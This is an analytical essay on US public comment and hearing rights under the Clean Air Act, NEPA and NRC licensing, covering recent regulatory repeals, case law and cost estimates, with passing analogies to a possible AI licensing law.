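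The Fifth Circuit's view fits the timetable better, because EPA has only 45 days to review a permit and 60 to answer a petition, which is little time to reconstruct a decision from decades ago. But the Tenth Circuit's view fits the wording of the regulation better, and EPA seems to have recognized this, because in January 2024 it proposed to amend the definition. The end of *Chevron* deference does not obviously undermine either decision, since the Tenth Circuit did not defer to EPA and the Fifth Circuit found EPA's reading persuasive without treating it as binding.

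Operating permits typically come up for renewal every five years, when the neighbor can object again. Under EPA's *Guidance on Streamlining Clean Air Act Title V Operating Permit Renewals* (2026), state agencies need not volunteer a justification for terms they leave unchanged, although those terms are not "entirely shielded from review." She may therefore have to challenge an old decision without a new explanation to respond to.

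The July 2026 proposal could make the disagreement between the courts matter more. If Texas stopped taking comments on minor construction permits, it could classify an expansion as minor without hearing from the public. Under the Fifth Circuit's decision, EPA could then refuse to revisit that classification when someone petitioned against the operating permit. That would leave the neighbor with a challenge in state court, if she learned of the construction permit in time, or an enforcement suit against the company.

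## Does environmental review under NEPA guarantee public comment?

The Clean Air Act's comment rights apply only to air pollution permits. NEPA, which took effect in 1970, applies across the federal government, including to agencies whose licensing statutes don't provide for a public hearing. For decades, an agency that planned to license a project with significant environmental effects had to publish a draft environmental impact statement (EIS), the detailed study NEPA requires, and let anyone comment on it.

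NEPA itself guarantees only an invitation to comment at the start, before the agency has written its environmental study. The duty to take comments on a draft came from regulations that the government has since repealed.

### What the statute requires

Section 102(2)(C) requires agencies to include a "detailed statement" in every recommendation or report on a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Before completing the statement, the lead agency must "consult with and obtain the comments of" any federal agency with legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), a compilation of the Act as amended. The agency must then make the statement public, together with the views of the federal, state and local agencies that set environmental standards. Both must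 also accompany the proposal through the agency's review process, the requirement at issue in *Calvert Cliffs*.

Under this section, other agencies comment and the public may read the result. The agency must release the statement only "as provided by section 552," the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified information and trade secrets. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental statement on storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because whether it planned to store them there was classified. An AI law that offered access to a safety case on the same terms might give the researcher a heavily redacted document.

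The notes to the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations* show that in 2023 Congress rewrote the list of topics a statement must cover but left the sentences on consultation and publication almost unchanged. Congress also added section 107(c), which requires an agency's notice of intent to prepare an EIS to include "a request for public comment on alternatives or impacts and on relevant information."

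Section 107(c) does not set a minimum comment period or require the agency to respond to comments. It also does not apply to an environmental assessment, the shorter study an agency usually prepares when it expects no significant effects or does not know whether to expect any. The Act calls an assessment a "concise public document" but does not require comment on it. Agencies write far more assessments than impact statements.

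Suppose a company asks the Department of Energy for a permit to run a power line across the Canadian border, and the department announces that it will prepare an EIS. A landowner on the route can respond to the notice by writing that the area has wetlands. She cannot object that the EIS maps her wet field as dry pasture, because the department has not written it yet. An AI law with the same wording would let the researcher suggest what the Secretary should test, but not criticize the test results.

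### The comment period on a draft

NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an office that advises the President. In 1970 President Nixon told it to issue guidelines on impact statements. *Public Comment on Environmental Impact Statements* (1971), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes the 1971 guidelines, which called on agencies to make draft statements public at least 90 days before acting.

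The article also reads section 102(2)(C) itself as covering "preliminary" statements. A challenger could use that reading to argue that the Act still requires agencies to publish drafts. The argument is difficult because the text refers to copies of "such statement," which most naturally means the finished one. Even if a court accepted it, agencies would not have to take comments on the drafts they published.

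In 1977 President Carter's Executive Order 11991 directed the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to replace the guidelines with regulations and required agencies to follow them. The Council on Environmental Quality (1978) then required agencies to prepare each environmental impact statement (EIS) in two stages. After finishing a draft, an agency had to request public comments, "affirmatively soliciting" them from people who might be interested or affected, and allow at least 45 days for them.

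The landowner could now point out the mapping mistake and attach photographs of her field under water. In the final statement, the department had to respond to her comment by changing the proposal, studying another route, improving the analysis, correcting the facts or explaining why her comment warranted none of these. If the draft had overlooked a responsible opposing view, the department had to discuss that view in the final statement. If the draft was too poor for anyone to analyze meaningfully, the department had to circulate a new draft of the inadequate part.

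The regulations also barred an agency from incorporating proprietary data into the statement by reference if the data was unavailable for review and comment. A company could still keep its data secret, but the agency then could not cite that data in place of an explanation. This would be a useful precedent for AI licensing, where much of the evidence for a safety case would belong to the developer.

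### How the regulations were lost

The 1978 regulations had a weak legal basis. The Act tells agencies to consult CEQ about their procedures but does not expressly let CEQ write binding rules for them. In 1989 CEQ's chairman, Alan Hill, asked a Senate subcommittee for that power, warning that regulations based only on an executive order were "always subject to challenge," but Congress did not grant it.

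The challenge to CEQ's authority to issue binding regulations succeeded 35 years later in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024), though nobody in the case had raised it. The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Park Service had approved a plan for sightseeing flights over parks near San Francisco without a full environmental review. The D.C. Circuit held that the agencies had wrongly used the existing flights as their baseline. Two of the three judges also wrote that CEQ lacked that authority. When the full court declined to rehear the case in January 2025, a majority of its judges said that conclusion was unnecessary to the decision, so later courts may not have to follow it.

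In February 2025, in *Iowa v. CEQ*, a federal district court in North Dakota agreed with the two judges and struck down CEQ's 2024 amendments. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, vacated the ruling in July 2025 because the case had become moot during the appeal.

By then, President Trump had revoked the Carter order through Executive Order 14154, issued on January 20, 2025, which also told CEQ to "propose rescinding" its regulations within 30 days. CEQ issued an interim final rule on February 25 that removed the regulations effective April 11, after a 30-day comment period. It made the repeal final on January 8, 2026.

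The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that CEQ received about 108,000 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. None changed the outcome, because CEQ concluded that without the Carter order it had to remove the regulations. In the interim rule, CEQ had said only that it "may lack authority" to keep them.

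Some commenters argued that Congress had approved the regulations by writing parts of them into the Act in 2023 and referring to them in many other statutes. CEQ replied that Congress passed all of those laws while the Carter order was in force, so Congress had at most accepted the President's decision to have regulations. Commenters also quoted a 2004 Supreme Court opinion that described CEQ as having "authority to issue regulations interpreting" NEPA. CEQ answered that the Court had not been deciding whether CEQ had that authority.

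CEQ seems to have the better argument about its own powers. When Congress wanted CEQ to make rules for managing a fund in 1984, the statute said so expressly. It is less clear that CEQ had to repeal everything, since an order to "propose" repeal suggests that the question was still open.

A later president could issue another order like Carter's, but opponents of the new regulations would rely on the reasoning in *Marin Audubon*. Only an act of Congress would securely restore the right to comment on drafts.

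### What agencies require now

Repealing CEQ's regulations did not by itself end the comment period, because agencies had their own NEPA procedures. Most of the large departments replaced theirs on June 30, 2025, and published the changes on July 3. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026), the new procedures generally follow a draft template CEQ had circulated in April and make publishing a draft EIS optional.

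The departments also moved much of the material from regulations into handbooks and guidance. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* (2025) that the departments kept binding regulations on the topics most useful to developers, such as exclusions from review and studies prepared by outside parties. The Department of Energy (2025) said it did not have to take comments before making the change, although it accepted them afterward.

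The table compares three departments with the 1978 regulations. The Transportation entry relies on Beveridge & Diamond's account from the summer of 2025.

| Procedures | Legal form | Comment at the start | Public comment on a draft EIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEQ's 1978 regulations (repealed) | Binding regulations | Required | Required, for at least 45 days |
| Interior (final rule, February 2026) | A short regulation and a longer handbook | Required | Optional; Interior must ask certain other agencies and the applicant |
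| Energy (revised July 2026) | Mostly guidance | Required by section 107(c) | Optional, as is publishing a draft |
| Transportation (2025) | A departmental order and some regulations | Required by section 107(c) | Optional, unless a surface transportation statute requires it |

Interior's version describes a comment process but leaves the agency much discretion over it. *New NEPA Regulations and Guidance* (Campbell 2026), written for a public lands advocacy group, explains that Interior must request comments at some "reasonable" time while it prepares an EIS and try to allow 30 days. But it is required to ask only the applicant and certain other governments, so it may leave the public out. For an environmental assessment, it only has to put the finished document online. Interior's guidance to its bureaus does describe meetings and other ways to involve the public, so a willing official can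 still run a process much like the old one.

At the Department of Energy, a landowner can still respond to the notice of intent, but she may then hear nothing until the final environmental impact statement. By then the department may have nearly settled on the route. If the statement wrongly describes her field as dry pasture, she can write to point out the mistake, but she has no right to a substantive reply before the department issues the permit.

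The NRC, which has its own environmental regulations, appears to be moving in the same direction. In July 2026 it proposed to stop publishing draft statements for comment. The farmer near the proposed reactor would then have one fewer document that might reveal a problem before the final decision.

The 2025 changes could not remove public participation that Congress had written into a licensing statute. The Department of Transportation recognized this for some surface transportation projects. The Army Corps of Engineers also adopted most of CEQ's template, but under the Clean Water Act it can issue a permit to fill a wetland only "after notice and opportunity for public hearings." Even if courts read those words as narrowly as in *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation*, a neighbor gets notice and can ask for a hearing, whatever the Corps decides about its environmental documents.

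### What a comment can change

A public comment under NEPA can inform an agency but cannot force it to refuse a license. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort in Washington State that threatened the area's mule deer. An appeals court held that the agency needed a detailed plan to reduce the harm. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had properly studied the effects.

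In the same opinion, the Court called the publication of an EIS, in draft and final form, a "springboard for public comment." It was describing a process that CEQ's regulations then governed, so it did not have to decide whether NEPA alone required that process.

Courts will now also examine the study itself less closely. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board wrote an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit found it inadequate because the Board had not fully examined the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the Board did not have to study those separate projects. It told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what an EIS covers and in how much detail.

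The Court added that a flawed EIS does not necessarily invalidate the license. A court may leave the agency's approval in place unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better study. The landowner would therefore have to show that the map was wrong, that relying on it was unreasonable, and probably that a correct map could have changed the department's decision.

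*Loper Bright* does not remove this deference, because *Seven County* mostly concerns an agency's factual and practical judgments about a particular study, not its reading of a statute. A court could still decide for itself whether section 107(c) requires an agency to do more than ask for comments.

*Seven County* is harder on opponents now that the comment period is gone. Under the old rules, the record that a court reviews would have included the landowner's photographs and the department's answer. Now it may contain only her early letter about wetlands somewhere in the area.

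In 2004 the Supreme Court held that people who had not raised an objection in their comments on an environmental assessment had forfeited it. A court could hardly apply that rule to a mistake that first appeared in a final environmental impact statement, when nobody had been able to comment on it.

### Was the repeal justified?

The case for repeal begins with the lack of statutory authority, and it is strong on that point. In 2023 Congress wrote parts of CEQ's regulations into the Act. It included the request for comment in the notice of intent but left out the comment period on drafts, although CEQ's regulations required both at the time. The omission looks deliberate, but Congress may have seen no need to enact a requirement that every agency already followed.

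Supporters' other argument is that the changes would speed up permitting. In its 2026 rule, CEQ quotes *Seven County* on "litigation-averse agencies" that took more and more time to write increasingly long environmental impact statements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Updated NEPA Procedures to End Permitting Paralysis* (2025) presents the changes as a fix for a broken permitting process.

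A 45-day comment period can explain only a small part of a review that takes years. Its indirect effect on the timeline may be larger, because staff must answer the comments, and any comment can raise an issue for a lawsuit, which the agency tries to prevent by doing more analysis. But *Seven County* already addresses that problem by making such lawsuits harder to win. An agency that no longer fears losing over a minor omission can answer a comment briefly, so the decision also weakens the case for abolishing comments.

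The main argument against repeal is that it removed a minimum standard common to all federal agencies. People who knew the 1978 regulations knew roughly what to expect from any agency, but they now have to find each agency's procedures and check whether those have changed. The environmental group CATF (2025) objected that the Department of Energy's "nonbinding and readily changeable" guidance would create uncertainty for developers as well as communities.

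The Department of Energy has since announced a revision of its NEPA guidance in *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (July 13, 2026)* (2026). It publishes the guidance on its website, outside the Code of Federal Regulations. The revision only added one exclusion from review, borrowed from the Coast Guard, but the department could amend its provisions on public comment just as easily.

CEQ dismissed the fear that public participation would suffer as "premature and speculative," because agencies would keep their own procedures and consult CEQ about any changes. That answer was reasonable in February 2025 but much less convincing when CEQ published it in January 2026. By then, more than a dozen departments and agencies had issued new or revised procedures, and the largest had mostly followed CEQ's template in making comment on drafts optional.

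The repeal also matters more because another 2023 amendment, section 107(f), lets the company that wants the permit prepare the EIS itself, under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. But without a comment period, the landowner has no chance to correct the company's map before the department adopts it, and the department's staff may never have seen her field.

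### Would the permitting bills restore it?

Congress amended NEPA again in July 2025 to let developers pay for faster reviews, but it did not change section 107(c). The main bill since then is the SPEED Act, H.R. 4776, sponsored by Representatives Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. The House passed it by 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025. In the Senate, it would need some Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

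The bill would mostly narrow environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them. It does not appear to create a statutory right to a comment period on a draft. Where an agency has held a comment period, the House version would let people sue only if they had commented in enough detail to alert the agency to the issue, and it would generally require them to sue within 150 days.

This would make a comment period more valuable to the landowner, but also riskier. If the department published a draft and she missed the comment deadline, she could lose her right to sue, but if it published no draft, that restriction might not apply to a mistake she first saw in the final statement. A developer worried about litigation might therefore ask the department to hold a comment period even though its guidance no longer requires one.

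## How do these laws treat amendments, emergencies and missed deadlines?

Most of the public's rights to comment or be heard apply to new licenses and permits. But license holders often ask to change the terms later, and sometimes an agency must act before a hearing can be held. The Atomic Energy Act, the Clean Air Act and NEPA all let agencies handle some decisions with less public participation or none, so how much say the public has depends largely on who determines which decisions qualify.

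### The gas at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left radioactive gas in the reactor building, which kept workers from starting the cleanup. NRC staff compared five ways to remove the gas and recommended venting it into the air. The agency took comments on the staff's assessment until May 16, 1980, then issued two orders on June 12 without a hearing. One changed the plant's license to let the owner release gas faster, as long as radiation doses beyond the site stayed within a limit. The other authorized the venting. Opponents, including Steven Sholly and the group People Against Nuclear Energy, asked the D.C. Circuit to stop the venting. The court refused, and the owner finished on July 11.

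The opponents won in November, after the action they had challenged was complete. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sholly v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), the NRC relied on a sentence in section 189(a) that lets it "dispense with such thirty days' notice and publication" for an amendment that involves "no significant hazards consideration." The NRC argued that the sentence also excused it from holding a hearing, because notice and a hearing go together. The court answered that the sentence covers only notice, and that it had already rejected the agency's reading in 1973. If someone requested a hearing, the NRC had to hold it before the amendment. Even the Justice Department, appearing for the United States, argued that the NRC had violated the Act.

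The NRC had a point that the sentence works oddly, since few people will know to request a hearing on an amendment if the agency gives no notice of it. The court admitted the paradox but said it had not arisen here, because the opponents' comments on the environmental assessment amounted to a request. That was a generous reading, and such comments would be unlikely to count under the NRC's present rules, which require a formal petition with contentions.

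The agency also argued that the venting order only lifted an earlier suspension and so was not an amendment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the order let the company do something its license did not otherwise allow. Nine years later, in the Pilgrim case, the First Circuit was less willing to find an amendment in a decision to let a plant resume operating.

### Congress moves the hearing

In an opinion on Justia, judges who wanted the full court to rehear *Sholly* warned that plants awaiting amendments might have to close for up to nine months. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but Congress changed the law first, in January 1983. Under the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review*, the NRC may now make an amendment to an operating license "immediately effective" if it finds no significant hazards consideration, even while a hearing request is pending. It must consult the state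 where the plant is located and regularly publish a list of such amendments.

The Supreme Court then vacated the 1980 decision. In an unpublished order, which appears in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sholly v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983), the D.C. Circuit explained that Congress had changed only the timing, so the NRC still had to hold a hearing afterward if the opponents wanted one. A later hearing is useful if the plant can reverse the change, but the gas in this case had been released almost three years earlier and could not be recovered.

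### What counts as a significant hazard?

The eCFR's *Issuance of amendment* gives the NRC's test. An amendment qualifies for the faster procedure if it would not do any of the following:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC has already evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

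The company applies the test first and sends its analysis with its request. NRC staff then publish a proposed finding and normally take comments for 30 days before they grant the amendment (regulation on FindLaw). The NRC now publishes its regular notices of these amendments about every two weeks instead of every four (NRC, 2026).

Suppose the reactor near the farmer is running, and its owner asks to raise the river level at which the plant must shut down. The farmer can comment on the proposed finding and separately petition for a hearing. But even if he has an admissible contention, the new level can take effect before the hearing is held.

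In an emergency, the staff can skip the comment period too. The regulation defines an emergency as a situation in which delay would shut the plant down, reduce its power, or keep it from restarting or returning to full power. This definition concerns lost electricity rather than danger to the public. The NRC will not skip the comment period if the company caused the emergency by applying late. If the matter is urgent but not an emergency, the agency may allow two weeks for comment or announce the change through local media.

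If the farmer thinks the staff have misjudged the hazard, he cannot appeal within the NRC and would have to go to court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hearings and report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, as of May 2025, the Commission would not accept petitions against the staff's finding, though it could review the finding on its own initiative. According to a digest of NRC decisions, licensing boards cannot review these findings either.

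The Ninth Circuit overturned such a finding in 1986, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store more used fuel in the two pools at Diablo Canyon, a California plant in an active earthquake zone. The amendment raised the limit for each pool from 270 fuel assemblies in racks bolted to the floor to 1,324 in free-standing racks. The company started replacing racks the day after the NRC approved the change, and the court stepped in to protect the second pool.

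Opponents argued that an earthquake could throw the new racks against each other or the walls. The NRC replied with an engineering analysis of why this would not cause a nuclear reaction. The majority held that the opponents should have had their hearing first, because the test is only whether a new kind of accident is *possible*. It also quoted the instruction in the congressional report on the 1983 law that the staff should not prejudge the merits or resolve "doubtful or borderline cases" in favor of acting first.

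The dissenting judge thought his colleagues were substituting their intuition for the NRC's expertise. He added that delay would force workers to install the racks underwater, after radioactive fuel had gone in. The majority's reading fits the word "possibility" better, but one of its arguments goes too far. The majority treated the NRC's willingness to hold a later hearing as a sign that the objection was serious enough for an earlier one. By that logic the 1983 law would hardly ever apply, because it exists for cases where the NRC owes someone a hearing.

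### Small changes to air permits

The Clean Air Act rules for operating permits sort changes by type. An administrative amendment corrects a typing error, records a new owner or makes a similar change, and the state agency can approve it without telling the public. A minor permit modification can affect how the plant runs, but it must not violate any existing requirement, significantly change the plant's monitoring or alter a cap that keeps the plant out of a stricter program. Anything larger generally goes through the full comment process.

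The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions* (2014) exempts minor permit modifications from the public participation required for other permit changes. Where EPA runs the permit program itself, the Code's *Administrative record, public participation, and administrative review* exempts minor modifications from most of the same public participation steps.

As at the NRC, the company classifies its own change first, certifying that it is minor and supplying a draft of the new permit terms. The state agency can disagree and require the longer process, and EPA and neighboring states get notice. But a state may let the company make the change on the day it files, at the risk of having to undo it, so people nearby might notice a different smell from the plant before they can find a public record explaining it.

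Someone who had no chance to comment on a permit change can probably still petition EPA to object, on the ground that the change was too large to count as minor. Going to state court may be harder, because section 502(b)(6) protects only people who commented, and anyone else depends on whatever access state law gives them.

### Exclusions and emergencies under NEPA

NEPA applies to a change in a license only if the agency's decision on it is a major federal action. Even then, the change may fall under a categorical exclusion, which covers types of actions that the agency has decided normally have no significant environmental effect. Excluded actions need neither an environmental assessment nor an environmental impact statement, so the public usually has no document to see.

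An agency both creates a categorical exclusion and decides whether a project qualifies for it. The National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) reports that since April 29 the NRC has had an exclusion for license amendments on fire protection, emergency planning, physical security and cybersecurity. Some of these subjects matter a good deal to people who live near a reactor. The NRC has since proposed exclusions tied to license renewals and even construction permits, according to Power Magazine.

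An opponent with standing can challenge an exclusion in court once the agency has acted. In *California v. Norton* (2002), the Interior Department had claimed an exclusion when it extended 36 undeveloped oil leases off the California coast. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the department had not explained at the time why the exclusion applied. A short explanation might have been enough, and a court would probably be less demanding now, after *Seven County*.

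NEPA has no emergency exception. CEQ's old regulations let an agency facing an emergency agree on "alternative arrangements" with CEQ. Since those regulations were repealed, agencies have relied on their own procedures. In April 2025 the Interior Department used President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency to shorten reviews to about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 days for an environmental impact statement. The next month it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah under the 14-day schedule.

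Courts have said little about what counts as an emergency. In 2008 the Council on Environmental Quality approved special arrangements for Navy sonar training after a judge had restricted the training to protect whales. The judge ruled that losing a lawsuit was not an emergency. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, but it did not decide whether the judge was right to reject the emergency claim.

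### What happens when an agency misses a deadline?

Some statutes give an applicant permission if the agency does not act in time. For example, a drug company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration stops it. Other statutes let a court order the agency to decide, but the agency can still refuse the license. The deadlines for air permits, environmental reviews and reactor licenses do not give permission by default.

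| Provision | Deadline | If the agency misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act section 165(c), construction permits | One year from a complete application | A court can order a decision |
| Clean Air Act sections 502(b)(7) and 503(c), operating permits | Generally 18 months from a complete application | A state court can order a decision |
| NEPA section 107(g), added in 2023 | One year for an environmental assessment, two for an EIS | A court sets a new deadline, normally within 90 days |
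| NEPA section 112, the paid fast track added in 2025 | 180 days from payment for an assessment; one year from the notice of intent for an EIS | The section provides no remedy of its own |
| ADVANCE Act section 207, certain combined licenses | 25 months from docketing | The NRC must explain long delays to Congress |

The Avenal power plant case shows what a court order can do for an applicant. Avenal Power Center applied to EPA in 2008 for a permit to build a 600-megawatt gas plant in California's San Joaquin Valley. EPA found the application complete that March but had not ruled on it two years later, when the company sued. Meanwhile, EPA had adopted a stricter standard for nitrogen dioxide, and it later began to regulate greenhouse gases from new plants.

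EPA argued that the one-year limit did not include the time its Environmental Appeals Board needed to hear objections to a permit. In May 2011 a federal district judge in Washington rejected that argument and ordered EPA to issue a final decision, including any appeal to the Board, by late August. EPA granted the permit and exempted the plant from the newer standards, reasoning that the company should not suffer for the agency's delay.

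Environmental groups challenged the exemption, and the Ninth Circuit struck down the permit in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2014). The judges sympathized with the company but held that the Act requires a new plant to meet the standards in force when EPA issues the permit. They found the text clear and did not rely on *Chevron*, so the decision should remain good law after *Loper Bright*. A rule granting permits by default after a missed deadline would have let Avenal build in 2009 without EPA finding that the plant met any standard.

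A state's failure to act on an operating permit application does not grant the permit. Section 502(b)(7) treats that failure as a final decision "solely" so that someone can sue over it. Either the company or a commenter can bring the suit, and the commenter may have more reason to, because section 503(d) generally lets a plant that applied on time keep operating while its application is pending.

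If an agency misses one of the deadlines added to NEPA in 2023, only the project's sponsor can petition a court. The agency can extend a deadline after consulting the sponsor, but it does not have to consult a landowner who needs more time to study the project's route. In 2025 Congress let sponsors pay 125 percent of the expected cost of a review in return for a shorter deadline. The House had wanted to bar lawsuits over these paid reviews, but the final law did not. The sponsor's right to petition a court covers deadlines in section 107, and the paid deadlines are in section 112, so a sponsor whose paid review is late might have to rely on the APA.

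The APA lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a judge can order an agency to take a required action but generally cannot dictate the result. A reactor applicant could seek such an order if the NRC missed a deadline in the ADVANCE Act, which itself requires only reports when a deadline is missed.

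The NRC has lost such a case before. The Energy Department applied in 2008 to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and a statute gave the NRC at most four years to decide, but the agency stopped work on the application. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ordered it to resume, although it had only about $11 million left for the work. The staff finished their safety evaluation in 2015, but the contested hearing remained suspended because Congress did not provide money to finish it.

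## What has public participation changed, and what has it cost?

Many supporters of licensing deadlines blame public procedures for slow decisions. Nicholas Bagley, a University of Michigan law professor, made the general case against those procedures in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He thinks the evidence is weak for both benefits that lawyers usually claim for hearings, comments and lawsuits: making agencies legitimate and keeping industry from controlling them. Every extra step gives somebody another chance to stop the agency. Organized groups that can pay lawyers are best placed to use those chances, so in his view procedure tends to protect the status quo, including harms that Congress created the agency to reduce.

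In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Leah Brooks and Yale law professor Zachary Liscow found that real spending per mile of new interstate highway more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that labor and material prices did not explain the rise. They suspect that residents' growing influence over routes and designs explains part of it. The timing fits, since NEPA and much of modern environmental litigation date from around 1970, but richer residents may also have wanted quieter and better-looking highways. In *Getting Infrastructure Built* (2025), Liscow favors hearing from a more representative group of the public early on and having fewer lawsuits later.

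Defenders of participation answer that outsiders catch mistakes, and that applicants are more careful when they know they might be caught. B. Paul Cotter, who led the NRC's panel of licensing judges, told a commissioner in a 1981 memorandum that staff and applicants prepare their reports more carefully when the public will examine them. People may also accept a plant more readily if they had a fair chance to object to it.

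Both sides make claims about what would have happened under different procedures, and agencies do not test this. The available figures can still rule out some of the stronger claims.

### How often do reactor opponents get a hearing?

Over the past 20 years, the NRC has granted a hearing in 60 percent of the proceedings in which someone asked for one, according to its March 2026 proposal. Opponents challenged nearly every application for an early site permit or a large reactor's combined license. They often contested license renewals but rarely amendments. A proceeding counts toward the 60 percent even if the board admitted only one of a petition's ten contentions.

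The NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year for the next five years. It assumes that it will grant requests in nine and that five of those nine will reach an evidentiary hearing. In the other four, the board may dismiss the admitted contentions before a hearing, or the company may resolve them by fixing its application, for example by adding the 2024 flood in the farmer's case. The NRC's figures don't separate corrections from dismissals, so they don't show how often petitioners improved an application.

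Earlier Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearings "often took years," according to Newsroom America, and the agency's *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* reports that past adjudications took well over 12 to 18 months. According to the March proposal, boards have taken about three and a half months on average to rule on a contention, and the evidentiary stage has usually run substantially longer than its target of about nine months. But a case could also stay open for long periods while the parties waited for the agency's staff to finish their review.

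The NRC has granted eight combined licenses for large reactors, and its boards held evidentiary hearings on opponents' contentions in four of those cases, which allows a rough comparison. The table uses each license's application and issue dates.

| Project | Applied | Licensed | Years, roughly | Evidentiary hearing on contentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | 4 | No |
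| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | March 2008 | March 2012 | 4 | No |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8 | Yes |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | June 2009 | April 2018 | 9 | Yes |
| Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9 | No |
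| North Anna 3, Virginia | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 | No |

The projects with hearings took about eight years on average and the others about six and a half. This difference doesn't show that a hearing adds a year and a half, because the two slowest licenses had no hearing. At North Anna, the company switched to a different reactor design partway through and later switched back. With only eight cases, one such change can outweigh any effect of a hearing. Opponents may also pick projects with harder sites or weaker applications, which would take longer anyway.

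All four hearings ended with a license. Of the eight projects, only Vogtle's two reactors have gone into service, so something other than the hearing kept most of these companies from operating a plant.

### When a licensing board refuses

Boards very rarely refuse a reactor license. The best-known refusal came in January 1984, when a board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating license for its Byron plant in northern Illinois, where the first of two reactors was almost finished. The Rockford League of Women Voters and other local groups had argued that the company could not vouch for its contractors' work. The board agreed. It was particularly worried about Hatfield, the electrical contractor, and was not confident that the company's quality checks had caught the bad work.

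Commonwealth Edison was still reinspecting samples of the work when the licensing board closed the record. In May 1984 an NRC appeal board vacated the denial. It agreed that the evidence so far did not support a license, but it thought the licensing board should have heard the results of the reinspection before refusing one. After a further hearing, the licensing board authorized the license in October.

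A critic of hearings could say that the opponents held up a sound plant for nine months, though workers were still finishing parts of it then. The opponents could reply that they made the company prove in public that the wiring was safe. It is harder to credit them with finding the problem, because NRC inspectors had already questioned the qualifications of the contractors' own inspectors, which led to the reinspection. The hearing kept the reinspection from being treated as a private matter between the company and the NRC staff.

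Opponents had a more lasting success against Calvert Cliffs 3, a planned reactor in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Act bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor license, and the American partner in the project had sold its share to the French utility EDF. A board ruled in 2012 that the project was ineligible for a license, and the commissioners upheld the ruling in 2013. Here too the staff had already told the company that its ownership was a problem.

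The Claiborne uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana is better evidence that outsiders can change a result, because the staff supported the license. Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991. In 1997 a board refused the license, partly because the staff had not properly studied the plant's effects on two Black communities next to the site. The commissioners reversed part of that decision in 1998 but still required more study, and the company withdrew.

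The same company applied to build a similar plant in New Mexico in December 2003 and had its license 30 months later, in June 2006. The first case had lasted about seven years. Both had determined opponents and a hearing on the record, so a formal hearing evidently does not have to take that long. The cases are not a perfect match, because the company had chosen a more welcoming site for the second plant. The commissioners had also set a schedule at the start of the second case.

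### What would shorter hearings save?

In March 2026 the NRC estimated that its proposed changes to contested hearings would save $51.7 million over 2026–2030, after subtracting the $0.3 million cost of writing the final rule. It multiplied each participant's hours per case by an hourly cost, and then by 75 cases.

| Participant | Hours per case under the old rules | Hours per case under the proposal | Five-year savings |
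|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $21.5 million |
| NRC judges and appeals staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $14.8 million |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | 3,050 | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $2.7 million |

Most of the estimated savings rest on assumptions. The NRC had limited data on its own staff's hours, no useful internal data on its judges' hours, and no data on what applicants or petitioners spend. It assumed that an applicant works slightly fewer hours than the staff and that a petitioner works half as many as the applicant. Applicants, petitioners and judges account for three-quarters of the savings before subtracting the cost of the rulemaking.

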